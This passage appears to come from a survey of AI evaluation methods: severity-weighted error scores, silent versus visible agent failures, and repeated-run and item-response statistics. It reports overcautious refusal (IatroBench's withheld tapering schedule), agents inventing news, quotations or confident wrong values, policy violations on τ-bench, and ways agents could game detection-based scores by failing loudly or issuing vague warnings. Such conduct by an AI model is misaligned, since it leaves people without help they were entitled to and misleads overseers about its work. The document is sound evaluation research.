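In the human check, three raters scored the 519 answers without knowing which model had written them, and also sorted the errors by type. Among the mildest errors, 71% were retrieval mistakes, where the model recalled the wrong fact, and none were fabrications. Among errors rated 2 or higher, only 14% were retrieval mistakes and 39% were fabrications. Part of this difference comes from the scale, which reserves its top two levels for fabrication. Even so, the results suggest that a developer who fixes many small factual errors may leave the worst errors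 unfixed.

The human raters agreed fairly well. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, their averaged scores reached 0.85 and a single rater's reached 0.66, while the averaged scores of the two model judges reached only 0.55. The judges were also too harsh. In a separate audit of 340 answers they had scored 2, a human reviewer thought about a third deserved 0 or 0.5. Slopes from the human scores ranked the 15 models in much the same order as the judges' slopes, but the human slopes are imprecise because they are based on only about 35 answers per model.

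*ERRORQUAKE* is a single-author preprint that uses queries written by a language model and includes none of the leading proprietary models. It supports reporting severity alongside accuracy, but not ranking models by the slope. Wang also found that merging the nine severity levels into five almost completely changed the models' ranking by slope.

### Errors that a reader can repair

Researchers in translation and speech recognition have weighted errors by severity for much longer. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (Nguyen and Zang, 2026) describes several examples, including a 2014 translation framework in which reviewers mark each faulty passage and weight it by severity. The paper itself is about optical character recognition, which turns images of text into machine-readable text.

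The standard score in that field is the character error rate, the number of characters a system gets wrong, adds or leaves out, divided by the length of the correct text. It counts one wrong character when "strategically" is misread as "strategicallv", and also when an agency's acronym, AGFD, is misread as ACFD. Any reader can correct the first error, but the second names a different organisation, with no sign of an error.

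Nguyen and Zang give each edit a severity between 0 and 1 instead of counting every edit as 1. The severity is based on a language model's judgement of whether a reader could notice and repair the error. In one 35-character line, a system made six edits, for an ordinary error rate of 6/35, or 0.171. The severities of those edits added up to 1.90, for a weighted rate of 0.054. One wrong word accounted for most of that total, while a changed capital and an extra space each had a severity of 0.

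Readers of English, Vietnamese and Chinese rated individual errors on the same scale. The 10% of errors that the model judged most severe contained 81% to 92% as much damage as the readers' own top 10%. The top 10% by ordinary error rate contained only 29% to 55% as much.

A much simpler method scored whole transcriptions as well as the severity-weighted rate or better. It ignores capitals, spaces and punctuation when counting errors, as many benchmarks do. Its scores correlated with readers' ratings at 0.93 in English, 0.90 in Vietnamese and 0.76 in Chinese, compared with 0.89, 0.87 and 0.76 for the severity-weighted rate. Nguyen and Zang therefore recommend the simpler score for whole transcriptions, and the severity-weighted rate for finding the worst errors or choosing between close competitors. When the severity-weighted rate and the ordinary error rate disagreed about which of two transcriptions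 was better, English readers agreed with the severity-weighted rate 71% of the time and with the simpler score 58% of the time. In Chinese the figures were 78% and 60%, but in Vietnamese the two did equally well.

Severity weighting also changes which systems score well. General models that read images as well as text tend to turn a misread word into another real word, such as "has" for "had", while older recognition programs more often produce non-words. The weighted score usually penalizes real-word errors more heavily because they are harder to notice. This is partly a result of the rating scale, whose levels depend on whether the error produces a valid word.

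### Harmful advice and harmful omission

HealthBench tests models on conversations about health. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), physicians write criteria for each conversation, each worth between −10 and +10 points, and a reply loses points for undesirable behaviour. The score for a conversation can therefore be negative. But good advice can also offset bad advice, so a reply that earns 12 points and loses 10 for a dangerous statement still ends with 2 points.

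Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, separate the harm of leaving out an action (an error of omission) from the harm of recommending one (an error of commission). The NOHARM benchmark uses 100 cases based on real questions from doctors to specialists at Stanford, plus 1,000 variants with changed details. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9. A rating of 9 means that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a rating of 1 means that recommending it could. The benchmark counts an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it as severe.

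The main score combines precision (*P*), the share of recommended actions that were appropriate, with recall (*R*), the share of appropriate actions that the system recommended:

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

Both shares weight harms by severity, counting mild harms as 1, moderate as 8 and severe as 24. A system that gives little advice may have high precision, but its low recall will reduce its score.

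The 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Wu and colleagues also calculated that doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any system they tested. A program that declines every question can outscore useful systems if *L* is high enough, but it would come last on NOHARM, which counts the harm each patient could suffer from getting no answer.

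The automatic grader often counted an action as missing when a reply implied it without stating it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling or follow-up. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often patients would be harmed. The comparison between systems is less affected, since the same grader scored them all.

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) contains 60 scenarios in which a model's safety training was likely to conflict with good medical advice. In one, a patient has ten days of alprazolam left, can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks and asks how to reduce the dose safely. In all five graded replies, Claude Opus warned that stopping suddenly can cause seizures but refused to give a tapering schedule. When a psychiatrist asked about the same situation, it gave one every time.

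IatroBench scores commission from 0 to 3 and omission from 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 looked safer than Claude Opus on commission (an average of 0.09 against 0.16) but worse on omission (1.13 against 0.79). This is weak evidence about the two models, because Claude Opus graded its own replies and GPT-5.2 sometimes used up its output limit and returned nothing, which counted as the worst kind of omission. But it illustrates how a test that scores only harmful statements favours a model that says less.

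### When the weights change little

Weighting errors by severity doesn't always change results much. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested a system on 150 questions about UK building regulations, with a weight of 3 for questions that affect life safety, 2 for compliance questions and 1 for the rest. Over 97 runs, weighting raised the error rate by an average of half a percentage point. In 87 of the 95 runs with full records, the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

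These weights could have raised the error rate by at most about 17%. The average question had a weight of 386/150, or 2.57, so if every error had fallen on a life-safety question, which had a weight of 3, the weighted error rate would have been 3/2.57, or about 1.17, times the plain one. The actual increase was about 4%. The weights were also assigned to questions, not errors, so a slightly wrong answer and a disastrous one to the same question counted equally. The result shows that this system's errors weren't concentrated on the life-safety questions, but it doesn't test whether weighting would reorder a group of systems.

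*Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) comes closer to testing that. It compares methods for deciding which of a model's answers to medical image questions are reliable enough to use. The ranking of the methods stayed almost the same when errors of low, moderate and high harm were weighted 1, 2 and 4, or 1, 3 and 9, instead of equally. On one dataset, however, the 1, 3 and 9 weights roughly halved the share of the workload that any method could handle with a weighted error rate of 20% or less. Gringras reached the same main conclusions with and without extra weight for urgent cases.

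### Who decides how bad an error is

The main objection to all these scores is that severity is subjective and depends on the situation. A wrong drug dose may be harmless in a novel but fatal in a hospital. A missing instruction may matter less to a psychiatrist, who can look it up, than to a patient with ten days of pills left.

Raters who share a context and a written scale agree to a useful extent. In NOHARM, the three physicians' ratings were within two points of each other for 95.5% of the actions they considered clearly appropriate or inappropriate. However, most of these specialists worked in academic hospitals and might agree less with doctors elsewhere. In IatroBench, agreement between two physicians was only moderate, at 0.578 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

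Agreement between graders also doesn't prove that the scale measures harm. IatroBench's second grader, a Gemini model, found no omission harm in 87% of the replies where Claude Opus had found some. The two physicians used the same rubric as Gemini and agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other. Gringras blames the rubric, which gives a refusal a low harm score if it refers the user to help they could reach. Graders who followed it would tend to overlook the same omissions.

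Raters who agree that one error is worse than another may disagree about how much worse. In NOHARM, physicians sorted harms into mild, moderate and severe, but Wu and colleagues chose the weights of 1, 8 and 24. They chose them because small changes to the weights hardly affected the ranking, which doesn't show that patients would consider a severe harm 24 times as bad as a mild one.

Weighting all errors equally is also a judgement, and giving an invented court case the same weight as a wrong middle name is harder to defend than most alternatives. The objection that weights depend on judgement is stronger against any particular set of weights than against grading errors by severity at all.

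Evaluators can often compare systems without agreeing on prices. If the levels run from 1 upwards and *c*₀ is zero, the expected cost can also be written as

Σ (*c*ₖ − *c*ₖ₋₁) × (share of questions with an error at level *k* or above)

If one system has fewer errors than another when counting those at or above each severity level, it has the lower expected loss under any weights that increase with severity. The choice of weights matters only when each system has the lower count at some levels, as with the two systems at the start of this section. One has more errors in total and the other has the only severe one, so the ranking depends on whether that error has a weight above 6. Publishing the counts at each level would let a hospital and a quiz app developer each rank the systems using their own weights.

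## Failures that show themselves and failures that do not

The harm an error does depends on its severity and on whether anyone notices it in time. If an agent reports that it couldn't read an invoice, a person can check the invoice before paying. If the agent misreads the amount and reports success, the company pays the wrong sum.

### Two agents with the same error rate

Suppose two agents each process 1,000 invoices and get 50 wrong. Agent H flags 45 of its errors and Agent K flags 20. A flagged invoice takes 10 minutes to handle, while an unflagged error is discovered after payment and takes 200 minutes to fix.

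| | Agent H | Agent K |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 45 | 20 |
| Errors not flagged | 5 | 30 |
| Minutes spent on flagged errors | 450 | 200 |
| Minutes spent on unflagged errors | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| **Total minutes** | **1,450** | **6,200** |

Both agents have an accuracy of 95%, but K's errors cost more than four times as much. In general, the expected cost per task is

*e* × [*d* × *c*₁ + (1 − *d*) × *c*₂]

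where *e* is the error rate, *d* is the share of errors that someone detects in time, *c*₁ is the cost of a detected error and *c*₂ is the cost of an undetected one.

This formula leaves out false alarms. If H also flags half of the 950 invoices it got right, and checking each takes 10 minutes, the false alarms add 4,750 minutes. H's total is then 6,200 minutes, the same as K's if K raises no false alarms. A detection rate is therefore of little use for judging an agent without the false-alarm rate.

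### What agents notice when a tool fails

Kraishan's fault-injection experiment measured both rates.

| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem | Difference from the false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A normal result | 306 | 26.8% | |
| A wrong value with no error message | 374 | 58.8% | 32.0 points |
| An explicit error | 936 | 91.3% | 64.5 points |

The 24 tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public test in which agents operate simulated services such as a travel-booking system or a file store. Kraishan tested six models, an ordinary version and a reasoning version from each of three families. The reasoning versions work through a problem at length before replying. Each faulty trial contained one fault, after which the tools worked normally, so the agent could recover by trying again.

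Another language model then read the tool call, its result and the agent's next message, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judge was not told which trials contained a fault. On 92 trials that a human also judged, the model and the human agreed 86% of the time. The judge could rely only on what the agent wrote, so an agent that noticed a fault without mentioning it counted as having missed it.

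Timeouts and corrupted values are the fairest comparison because both typically occurred at the same early step. Agents noticed 91.6% of the timeouts and 58.8% of the corrupted values. They noticed the other two explicit faults, a missing tool and a renamed parameter, about as often as the timeouts, although each requires a different response. This suggests that agents react mainly to the error message and much less to whether a result makes sense.

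The 58.8% would be hard to interpret without the fault-free trials, because an agent that objected to every result would score 100%. If agents would have objected to 26.8% of the corrupted results even without the corruption, then the corruption prompted an objection in about 44% of the remaining trials (32.0/73.2). False alarms matter more when faults are rare. If 50 of every 1,000 tool results were corrupt, agents with these rates would object to about 29 of them and to about 255 correct results, so only about one objection in ten would concern a corrupted value.

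Kraishan also told one pair of models to check, after every tool call, whether the result was what they expected. They noticed 59.6% of corrupted values with the instruction and 60.6% without it. Across all the faults, the reasoning models noticed 9.3 percentage points fewer than their ordinary counterparts, changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and recovered about as often. This is weak evidence about reasoning models in general, because there were only three pairs of models and just one showed a clear difference.

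A grader that checks only the final state of a simulated service would miss some errors, because an agent that reads a wrong account balance can pass it on to the user without changing anything in the account. Kraishan compared the service's final state after trials with corrupted values to its state after a separate fault-free run. The two matched in 60.4% of trials, and two fault-free runs of the same task matched in only 63.3%, so the corrupted values seemed to do little damage by this measure.

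### When the answer depends on the wrong value

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) graded the final answer instead in *RITE*. They took records of nine e-commerce workflows, such as recommending products or summarising a live sales broadcast, and ended each one at a chosen tool result. They made three versions of each record, with the correct value, a plausible wrong value or an obvious failure. Ten language models continued from each version, so every model received the same error at the same point. The researchers chose questions whose answers depended on the affected value.

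| Version | Models noticed the problem | Models completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | | 72–83% |
| Obvious failure | 47–59% | 51–56% |
| Plausible wrong value | 21–34% | 28–40% |

The ranges run from the lowest-scoring model to the highest. A plausible wrong value roughly halved the success rate, and every model did better when the failure was obvious. The noticing rates are lower than Kraishan's partly because, to be counted, a model had to flag a suspected error and also act on it.

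In one case, the researchers changed the category of an article in a user's reading history from stocks to cats. The model GLM-5.2 searched the user's other activity and found comedy and daily-life videos. It treated the lack of finance videos as evidence that the user was interested in pets, and recommended cat food and litter.

The models could have recovered from all of these errors by calling the original tool again, which returned the correct value. When a model noticed the wrong value, it completed the task 66% of the time if it called the tool again and 39% if it didn't. Some models got the correct value back but didn't use it. One retrieved the right start and end times for a broadcast, then replaced them with a ten-minute window of its own and reported the wrong final comment.

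The researchers also had three models stop and consider whether each tool result was trustworthy before using it. All three noticed more errors and called the original tool again more often, but their success rates rose much less, and Claude Opus 4.8's didn't rise at all. This differs from Kraishan's result, perhaps because a separate step is harder to skip than one line in the instructions. However, Zhang and colleagues report noticing rates only for the two faulty versions, so the models may have become more suspicious of every result, including the correct ones.

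A language model judged whether each task was complete. In a sample of 100 runs, it accepted 69, while a majority of human raters accepted 89, so the success rates may be too low. The comparison between the three versions is more reliable because the same judge graded them all.

### Wrong answers that leave no sign

In both of those experiments, the researchers decided which failures would be silent. *SPRING-5* (Huang, 2026) counted how many wrong answers turned out to be silent. The benchmark has 20 tools, and each tool's description leaves out or obscures one rule, such as what a returned number represents. An agent may then call the tool correctly but misunderstand the number and report it with confidence.

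Huang classed a wrong answer as silent if the record of the run contained no rejected call, no refusal and no retry.

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 2,644 | 664 |
| Wrong answers | 1,597 | 303 |
| Silent wrong answers | 857 | 153 |
| Silent, as a share of wrong answers | 54% | 50% |
| Silent, as a share of all runs | 32% | 23% |

Sol, the stronger model, gave fewer wrong answers, but about half of them were still silent.

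Huang's main measure, the cost index, doesn't separate silent errors from loud ones, and neither does accuracy. The index divides the number of tool calls counted against the agent by the number an ideal solution needs, and every wrong answer counts as the full allowance of 25 calls. An agent that makes one call and confidently reports a wrong number gets the same penalty as one that hits repeated errors and gives up. Counting only the calls actually made would reward agents for giving up early, but with the fixed penalty, readers need the separate count to see how many errors were silent.

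Huang planted the defects and chose them partly for their silence, so the 54% is not an estimate for ordinary software. But that choice didn't determine the result. Huang expected 13 of the tools to produce mostly silent errors, but with Luna only seven of them did, along with four of the other seven tools. Labeling a fault "silent" by its design is therefore risky without checking what agents do when they encounter it.

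A monitor built on these signs would also raise false alarms. Agents using a poorly described tool often make extra calls before reaching the right answer, so a retry doesn't show that the final answer is wrong.

The datasheet study, *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, looked for signs of failure in the list of tools an agent had used instead. Its check caught all 50 planted failures because they were built to match it. The check raised no alarms on 207 normal runs, but those runs repeat the same 25 claims across three models, so they are less informative than 207 separate tests. Allowing for the repetition, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 11% per claim.

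In a harder test, the tools worked but returned either nothing or text from the wrong datasheet. In 100 such runs, the agents mostly declined to answer or failed to finish. They answered eight times. All eight answers were wrong, and six were accurate readings of the wrong datasheet. The tool-use check can't detect these errors because the agent used all the right tools.

The study began with a real silent failure, which is better evidence that the problem exists than the planted ones. A setting meant to keep one model's answers in a fixed format had also stopped it from calling tools. The model still gave the right values, but it invented quotations from a datasheet it had never opened. A person found this by reading the record of a run.

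### Incidents in a working system

Experiments with planted faults can't show which faults occur in ordinary use or how long they last. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, followed one personal assistant system for eight weeks. The system runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner through messaging apps. Wu built the system and runs it with help from Claude.

Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while all its automatic indicators showed it as healthy. The failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. A person reading the system's output found about 70% of them, although the system had 4,286 software tests and 827 other automatic checks.

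In one incident, a badly encoded character caused a request to fail, and a logging mistake saved the error messages where the next model's news input should have been. That model wrote an analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent to its owner as a routine report. The error messages clearly showed that the request had failed, but the model's analysis hid the failure. Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible" because the system turns an error message into a believable false statement.

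The longest incident involved a backup that failed for 60 days because the operating system had denied it access to a disk. The operating system also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, so they returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. In another case, 67 of the automatic checks had passed for months without testing anything, because a mistake had left them with no code to run.

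Some failures were visible but gave no useful information. For two days an evening report failed with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" because daytime jobs had used up a provider's free allowance. The provider's reply included this explanation, but three pieces of software in turn dropped part of it. A metric that scored only how visible a failure was would give that message full credit.

Wu also asked whether the automatic checks in place before each of the first 15 incidents could have caught it. They could have given a partial warning of two incidents but could not have fully caught any. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. The checks that Wu added afterwards would have at least partly blocked 13 of the 15 from recurring.

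A case series from one site is good evidence that a kind of failure can happen, and a detailed series can show how it happens. Wu's records show that an agent system can pass thousands of tests while sending its owner invented news. They also show how long errors persist in use, which benchmarks rarely measure.

Wu's series includes only incidents with a silent phase and has no count of successful jobs, so it can't show what share of all failures were silent or how often jobs failed. This selection also makes the software tests look worse than they are, because faults that tests caught early never became incidents. Wu acknowledges that the owner may be unusually attentive, and the share of failures found by a reader could be much lower at another site. Wu and Claude classified the incidents with no independent reviewer, and Claude drafted the paper.

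### Failures missing from the record

The 60-day maximum is probably too low for a different reason. A failure that nobody has noticed can't appear in Wu's series, so the longest-lasting failures may be missing.

In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) argue that this bias affects the engineering record as a whole. They studied gateways, which are programs that pass requests between an application and several companies' language models. Ordinary monitoring checks for error codes, slow responses and crashes, so engineers are alerted to loud failures and then investigate, fix and document them. Silent failures trigger no alert and seldom reach the public bug lists that researchers use to learn what goes wrong.

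Pandey and Singh found a silent failure while testing their own gateway. It preserved context almost perfectly with five conversations running at once, but its success rate fell to about 28% with 100, because the conversations were overwriting one another's histories. Every request still returned the standard code for success. The researchers noticed only because they happened to be measuring whether conversations stayed coherent.

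The mechanism is convincing, but the catalogue is too small to show how much it matters. Three of its five entries are loud failures and two are silent. Silent failures may be rarer, or they may be common but mostly undiscovered. For example, suppose a company's log lists 90 loud failures and 10 silent ones. If staff notice 90% of loud failures and 10% of silent ones, the company has had 100 of each. If they notice every silent failure, it has had only 10 silent failures.

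Planting faults in a working system can help tell these cases apart. If staff find 4 of 20 planted silent faults and 10 real ones, a rough estimate of the real total is 50. The estimate assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. Wu used a simpler version of this method, breaking the system on purpose to see whether each check would respond, which revealed the 67 empty checks.

### Scoring a failure by what it reveals

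A benchmark that rewarded diagnostic failure would need to record whether the agent finished the task, whether it raised an alarm, whether it did so before taking an irreversible action, and whether the alarm identified the step that went wrong. It would need the same record for runs with no fault. Zhang and colleagues' three versions of each task are a good starting point, provided the evaluator also counts alarms on the correct version.

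The simplest way to game a score based only on detection rate is to raise an alarm on everything. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate removes the reward for this, because an agent that always raises an alarm gets 100% − 100% = 0, the same as one that never does. But the subtraction gives the two rates equal weight, regardless of how much harm each kind of error does or how rare faults are.

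Assigning a penalty to each outcome takes both into account. In the invoice example, an agent that made the same 50 errors and flagged all 1,000 invoices would require 10,000 minutes of checking, which is worse than either H or K. If an unflagged error took more than about 327 minutes to fix, though, flagging everything would beat K. In that case, a person ought to check every invoice that K processes, and flagging them all adds no information. Very large penalties for wrong answers similarly favour a program that always abstains.

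If a benchmark ranks agents by the share of their failures that are loud, an agent can also improve its score by failing more often. An agent with 10 loud failures and 10 silent ones scores 50%. If it then fails loudly on 80 tasks it used to complete, it scores 90%, even though it has just as many silent failures and completes much less work. Reporting silent failures as a share of all tasks avoids rewarding this. A success should also score higher than a well-reported failure, or an agent could gain by failing on purpose and explaining why.

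Vague warnings are harder to deal with, because an agent could end every reply with "some of these figures may be wrong" and claim credit whenever one was. Requiring it to name the doubtful figure or the tool call behind it would help, and an evaluator who planted the fault can check the answer automatically. But developers could then train agents to recognise the benchmark's particular faults. The datasheet check found every fault that matched its rules but could not detect an agent reading the wrong document. A benchmark would therefore need to keep some kinds of fault secret and replace them regularly.

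## What repeated runs and item statistics reveal about failures

A single run can't distinguish a repeatable agent, which always fails the same tasks, from an erratic one, which has the same chance of failing any task on each attempt. If both score 90%, running each task eight times tells them apart.

| | Erratic agent | Repeatable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 90% | 90% |
| Passes a task at least once in eight attempts | almost 100% (1 − 0.1⁸) | 90% |
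| Passes a task on all eight attempts | 43% (0.9⁸) | 90% |

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Evaluators call the second-row figure pass@k, where k is the number of attempts, and the third-row figure pass^k. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analytical work, traces pass@k to a 2021 paper on code-writing models and pass^k to τ-bench, a 2024 test of simulated customer-service agents. When k is 1, both equal the average pass rate.

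Pass@k favours agents whose results vary between attempts. It suits work where a checker, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs, can pick out the good attempts. For a customer-service agent that issues a real refund on each attempt, nobody can discard the bad attempts, so pass^k is suitable because it favours agents that succeed consistently.

Evaluators usually run more attempts than k and average over the possible selections. If an agent makes *n* attempts at a task and passes *c* of them, the estimates are

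pass@k = 1 − (*n* − *c* choose k)/(*n* choose k)

pass^k = (*c* choose k)/(*n* choose k)

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the first formula and *WRIT* (2026) the second. For example, suppose an agent passes three of four attempts. The four attempts form six pairs. Every pair contains at least one pass, so pass@2 is 1. Only three pairs contain two passes, so pass^2 is 0.5. Squaring the pass rate of 0.75 would give 0.56, and this shortcut overstates pass^k on average.

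A repeatable failure is also easier to diagnose. A developer can change one thing and rerun the failing task. If it now passes, the change probably worked. A failure that occurs one time in ten takes ten runs to appear, on average. After a change, the developer would need 29 passes in a row before the old failure rate became an unlikely explanation (0.9²⁹ is just under 5%).

*DMAIC-Bench* reports that GLM-5.3-Flash failed all three attempts at all 18 tasks in a category labelled "divert". In a category labelled "go", it passed 54% of tasks at least once but only 31% every time. The "divert" failures suggest that the model consistently gets something wrong about one kind of task.

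Repeatable failures have the disadvantage of falling on the same people. If the repeatable agent always mishandles a customer's request, asking again won't help, whereas the erratic agent would succeed on a second try nine times in ten.

### Twenty attempts at office work

Real agents fall between these two extremes. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave each model 20 attempts at each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or granting an employee access to software. An attempt passed only if it left the company's records in the right state, with no unwanted changes. Their pass@20 and pass^20 figures for two open-weight models divide the tasks as follows.

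| Share of tasks that the model | Kimi-K3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| passed on all 20 attempts | 17.6% | 10.9% |
| passed on some attempts | 76.3% | 78.4% |
| never passed | 6.1% | 10.7% |

Both models passed about half of their attempts on the tasks in the middle row, so a single run was close to a coin toss for roughly three-quarters of this work.

Claude Opus 5 was more likely to fail the same tasks repeatedly. It passed 66.5% of attempts and passed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. An agent with a 66.5% chance of passing any attempt at any task would pass all 20 attempts on about 3 tasks in 10,000, so most of Claude's failures must have fallen on a limited set of tasks. The choice of metric also changes the ranking. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth among the ready-made models on average pass rate, seven points behind GPT-5.4, but second on pass^20, ahead of GPT-5.4.

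Some of the variation may come from the test instead of the agent, because another language model played the customer and its replies could differ from run to run. Pass^20 requires all 20 attempts to succeed, so the agent fails the whole task if a confused customer makes one attempt fail.

When graders award partial marks, the result also depends on the pass mark. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ranks agents by pass^3 with a pass mark of 0.75. Raising the mark to 0.80 hardly changed the ranking, with a correlation of 0.93 between the old and new orders, but raising it to 0.90 reduced the correlation to 0.74.

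### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues treat repeatability as one of four dimensions of reliability. They took these dimensions from safety-critical engineering and measure them with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Question | Main calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result each time? | (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of runs it passes |
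| Robustness | Does it cope with changed conditions? | Accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | 1 minus the Brier score of its stated confidence |
| Bounded severity | How bad are its violations of the rules? | 1 minus (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations) |

Consistency also covers whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of time and money on each run. The overall reliability score is the mean of the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues report severity separately, because an average could hide the catastrophes caused by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

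The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 research tasks that require browsing the web and working with files. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and left out 24 others in which earlier researchers had found errors. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail.

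The published version differs from the February 2026 preprint in ways that affect the numbers. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which shows the current results, the old consistency formula gave a task zero unless all five runs agreed, so an agent that passed four of five runs scored the same as one that passed three. The new formula gives these agents 0.36 and 0.04. Consistency scores ranged from 30% to 75% in Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's *New Paper*, an article about the preprint. The tracker now shows 0.55 to 0.87, but these ranges can't show an improvement because the formula changed.

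Under the new formula, an agent that passes at random half the time scores 0.2 on average instead of 0 when there are only five runs, because its runs sometimes agree by luck.

The team also added newer models and blocked three ways agents could get GAIA's answers, including from copies online. While checking the software, they found that agents had repeatably failed every task with an Excel file because the test setup was missing a component.

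### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

These corrections did not change the main finding. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only a little. The newer models made moderate gains on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

Progress in accuracy and progress in reliability are hard to compare because the scales differ. Across the tracker's 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The least accurate agent gets a reliability score of 0.69 partly because it fails so consistently, and its score for consistent outcomes, 0.80, is the fifth highest in the table. Robustness is near its ceiling for most agents, so it has little room to rise. The comparison of newer models with their predecessors on GAIA avoids this problem because it uses only the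 reliability scale.

Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of accuracy, but the Brier score they use for predictability isn't. An agent that always claims 100% confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. Predictability accounts for more than three-quarters of the gap in overall reliability between the tracker's first and last agents, so some of the improvement in reliability may just be accuracy counted again. That strengthens the case that consistency has lagged.

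The tracker's separate columns are more useful than its overall reliability score. Two agents have almost the same accuracy, 50.3% and 49.9%, but score 0.55 and 0.67 for consistent outcomes. The less consistent agent has the higher overall score because it does better on the other dimensions, so that score would mislead a company that needs the same answer every time.

The tracker also reports how often an agent was more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 0.5. The most accurate agent in the table, which got 80% of tasks right, scored only 0.54, so its stated confidence barely helps identify the 20% it got wrong.

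High robustness scores also call for caution. Most agents coped well when tools failed, but the researchers injected faults in connections, authentication and tool calls, which tend to produce visible errors. Kraishan's experiment suggests that agents would do worse with plausible but wrong values. Reworded instructions caused more trouble than failing tools did, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to run a different search.

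### Fewer violations, but not always milder ones

Newer models broke rules less often, and severe violations became rare but did not disappear. On τ-bench, the researchers checked for unauthorised changes to bookings, wrong charges or refunds, skipped identity checks, and customers persuading the agent to ignore a policy. Wrong amounts of money were the most common violation.

The tracker's figures show why the frequency and severity of violations need separate columns. An agent with 28% accuracy broke a rule on 14% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.27 on a scale where the worst violations count as 1. An agent with 79% accuracy broke a rule on only 6% of tasks, but with an average severity of 0.53. These averages may rest on few cases, since each agent attempted 26 τ-bench tasks five times, for only 130 runs.

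The severity scale is also lenient. The language model GPT-4o scored each error from 0 to 10. Its instructions describe scores of 6 to 8 as "high" and give exposed personal data as an example, but the metric counts those scores as medium, with a weight of 0.5. The researchers report no human check of the severity scores and list human validation as future work.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think unsupervised, high-stakes work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures became tolerable, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. They concede that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. Extending the preprint's trend in a straight line would bring agents to full reliability in three years, although they expect each further tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as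 hard as the last.

A system doesn't need to be as reliable when a person reviews its work. A programmer can reject an assistant's bad suggestion and ask for another, so pass@k better reflects the assistant's usefulness than that of an unattended agent, which has nobody to reject its mistakes.

### How much a question reveals about ability

Repeated runs show how a system's results vary from one attempt to the next. Item response theory (IRT), a method from the design of human exams, compares many systems on the same questions to identify which questions best distinguish them. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that accuracy gives every question equal weight, even those that nearly all models get right or nearly all get wrong.

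In the widely used two-parameter version, the chance that a system passes a question is

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the system's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty, the ability at which a system has a 50% chance of passing. The discrimination, *a*, sets how steeply that chance rises around *b*. A computer estimates all three from a table of which systems passed which questions.

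The amount a question is expected to reveal about a system's ability is its information:

*a*²*P*(1 − *P*)

With *a* = 1, a question provides 0.25 units of information when the system has a 50% chance of passing and about 0.05 when it has a 95% chance. Information adds up over questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. Reaching a standard error of 0.5 takes 16 questions at *P* = 0.5 but 85 at *P* = 0.95. Doubling *a* makes a question four times as informative at the same *P*.

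These are averages over both possible results. At *P* = 0.95, the evaluator learns almost nothing from a pass and a good deal from a failure, but failures are rare.

When all systems answer the same questions, the two-parameter model ranks them by the total discrimination, *a*, of the questions they pass. Failing a highly discriminating question therefore lowers a system's total more than failing one that strong and weak systems pass about equally often. If every question had the same *a*, the ranking would match the ranking by accuracy. As expected, *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) finds on several benchmarks that the two rankings differ more where discrimination varies more.

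*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes two models that both scored 83.3% but had estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6, because the first model did better on the harder and more discriminating questions. Re-ranking models by ability moved 23% of them more than ten places on GSM8K and 31% on HellaSwag.

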